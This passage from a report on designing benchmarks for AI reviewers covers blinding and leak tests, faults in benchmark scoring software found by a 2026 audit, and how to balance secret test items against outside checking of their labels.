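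In some trials, it helps to ask participants earlier which treatment they think they received. *Evaluating blinding in trials of endometrial scratching* reports on women randomly assigned to guess their treatment early or late. In a benchmark, organizers could ask reviewers to guess each study's label from the file names and formatting before reading it. They could also take 100 sound studies, make harmless edits to half of them with the methods used to seed flaws, and ask reviewers which ones were edited. The edits don't affect the studies' merits, so a reviewer who does clearly better than chance must be noticing traces of editing.

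"Don't know" answers also make the index harder to interpret. In a surgical trial described in *A mixed methods approach to assess the reliability of a test*, researchers asked undecided patients to guess anyway. The index rose from 0.15 to 0.38 in one group and fell from 0.31 to 0.08 in the other. With 13 patients in each group, a few answers were enough to shift it this much. Investigators using the index should record both the first answer and the forced guess.

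The final report should separate errors, abstentions and technical failures, as Waks and Glocker did, because what looks like an abstention can be a technical failure. Naboulsi's judge called 188 of the 6,852 citations unverifiable, and its notes on at least 45 of these mention that a website had refused access. The judge might have settled those cases if it had been able to open the pages.

### Checks that mislead

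The software that runs these tests can fail without producing an obviously wrong number. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) tested two small open models on five safety benchmarks. They edited questions in ways that either should or shouldn't change the answer, and recorded the mistakes they found in their own procedure.

One edit was meant to change how the prompt labelled the answer options, but it was made in one part of the software while the scorer built its prompts in another. On two benchmarks, every "edited" prompt was therefore identical to the original. Investigators comparing shown and withheld ground-truth labels could make the same mistake. If the label never reaches the prompt, the two scores will match, and the investigators may conclude that the reviewer ignores labels. Saving the exact text the model receives in each condition and comparing the two versions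 would catch this.

The program reading the answers could parse only 44% of one model's answers on one benchmark, and it counted the rest as wrong. An edit to an answer's style could therefore change the score even if the answer itself stayed the same. In a reviewer benchmark, a model might lose marks in the same way for writing "the comparison is unfair" instead of "invalid".

On one benchmark, a model scored 100% on an early run because the loading software, which the investigators hadn't written, always put the correct options first. The labels leaked through the order of the options, and shuffling the options fixed the problem.

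Li, Fan and Zhuang introduced a new problem while repairing the first. Their revised scorer looked for two possible answers among the model's 50 most likely next words. For most questions it found neither, so it defaulted to the more common label. Harmless edits then appeared to have exactly no effect, which is what a good benchmark should show. The researchers noticed the problem only when they inspected the underlying probabilities.

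Their last two problems concerned the analysis. An older version of the software had estimated uncertainty as if the original and edited questions were unrelated, instead of comparing each question with its own edited version. Their main measure also rewarded models for changing their answers when an edit changed, for example, the group that a question was about. On a benchmark of social bias, a fair model should give the same answer whichever group the question mentions, so a low value could mean a fair model or a broken test. In the tuning case, a reviewer's verdict should change when the run counts change but not when the file name does, and a single measure of "sensitivity" would not distinguish the two kinds of change.

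The study proposes six checks, including one that a model must beat a trivial baseline before anyone interprets its results. One model scored 34.0% on the bias benchmark, where guessing among three options gives 33.3%, so its consistent answers were not evidence of fairness. None of the ten combinations of model and benchmark could have passed all six checks, because two of the checks weren't fully in place. The study covers only two models and one team's software, so it shows that such faults occur but not how common they are. Its most practical recommendation is to publish a log of every fault, with how the team found it and how much the results changed.

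### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

A log like that helps outsiders judge the procedure, but they also need to see the cases and labels, and publishing those would let later models train on them. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) describes the same trade-off across AI testing, between the transparency and reuse of open benchmarks and the secrecy of closed ones.

The main argument for openness is that total scores can't reveal wrong labels or clues. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that investigators should normally publish each question, the test conditions, and every model's response and score. Its repository, OpenEval, contains more than 10.7 million responses to over 160,000 items. Anyone with this data could try the earlier length rule, or look for cases that every strong reviewer "fails" because the label is wrong.

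Outside checks are rare. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected about 100,000 published results on 635 benchmarks. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their figures differed by more than 5% in about half of cases. Different settings may explain some of these differences, but readers often can't check, because 96.5% of the results lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test.

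Investigators can't withdraw a published label once models have trained on it. A wrong label in a secret file also does damage, but they can correct it. This is a reason to keep the live cases secret, provided someone outside the team can check them.

*M-GATE* (2026), a language benchmark, keeps its live items private and publishes its methods, its results and some examples that were never part of the test, including 10 to 20 grammar items for each language. The examples show readers what kind of question the models face, but readers still have to trust that the labels on the live items are right.

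Investigators can publish more than that without exposing any answers. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for clinical trials, tells researchers who claim blinding to describe how they achieved it. For a reviewer benchmark, this description would include the list of permitted fields, the labelling rules, the leak test results and a hash of the label file. *CleanScore* kept its control items private only until scoring was complete, and a benchmark that retires cases after each round can do the same.

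The investigators could let outsiders draw a random sample of the cases still in use and check the labels under a confidentiality agreement. If the outsiders found 10 wrong labels in a sample of 100, the error rate for the whole set would probably be between about 5% and 18%. The investigators could publish that range beside every score and replace the 100 cases if they had any doubt about who had seen them.
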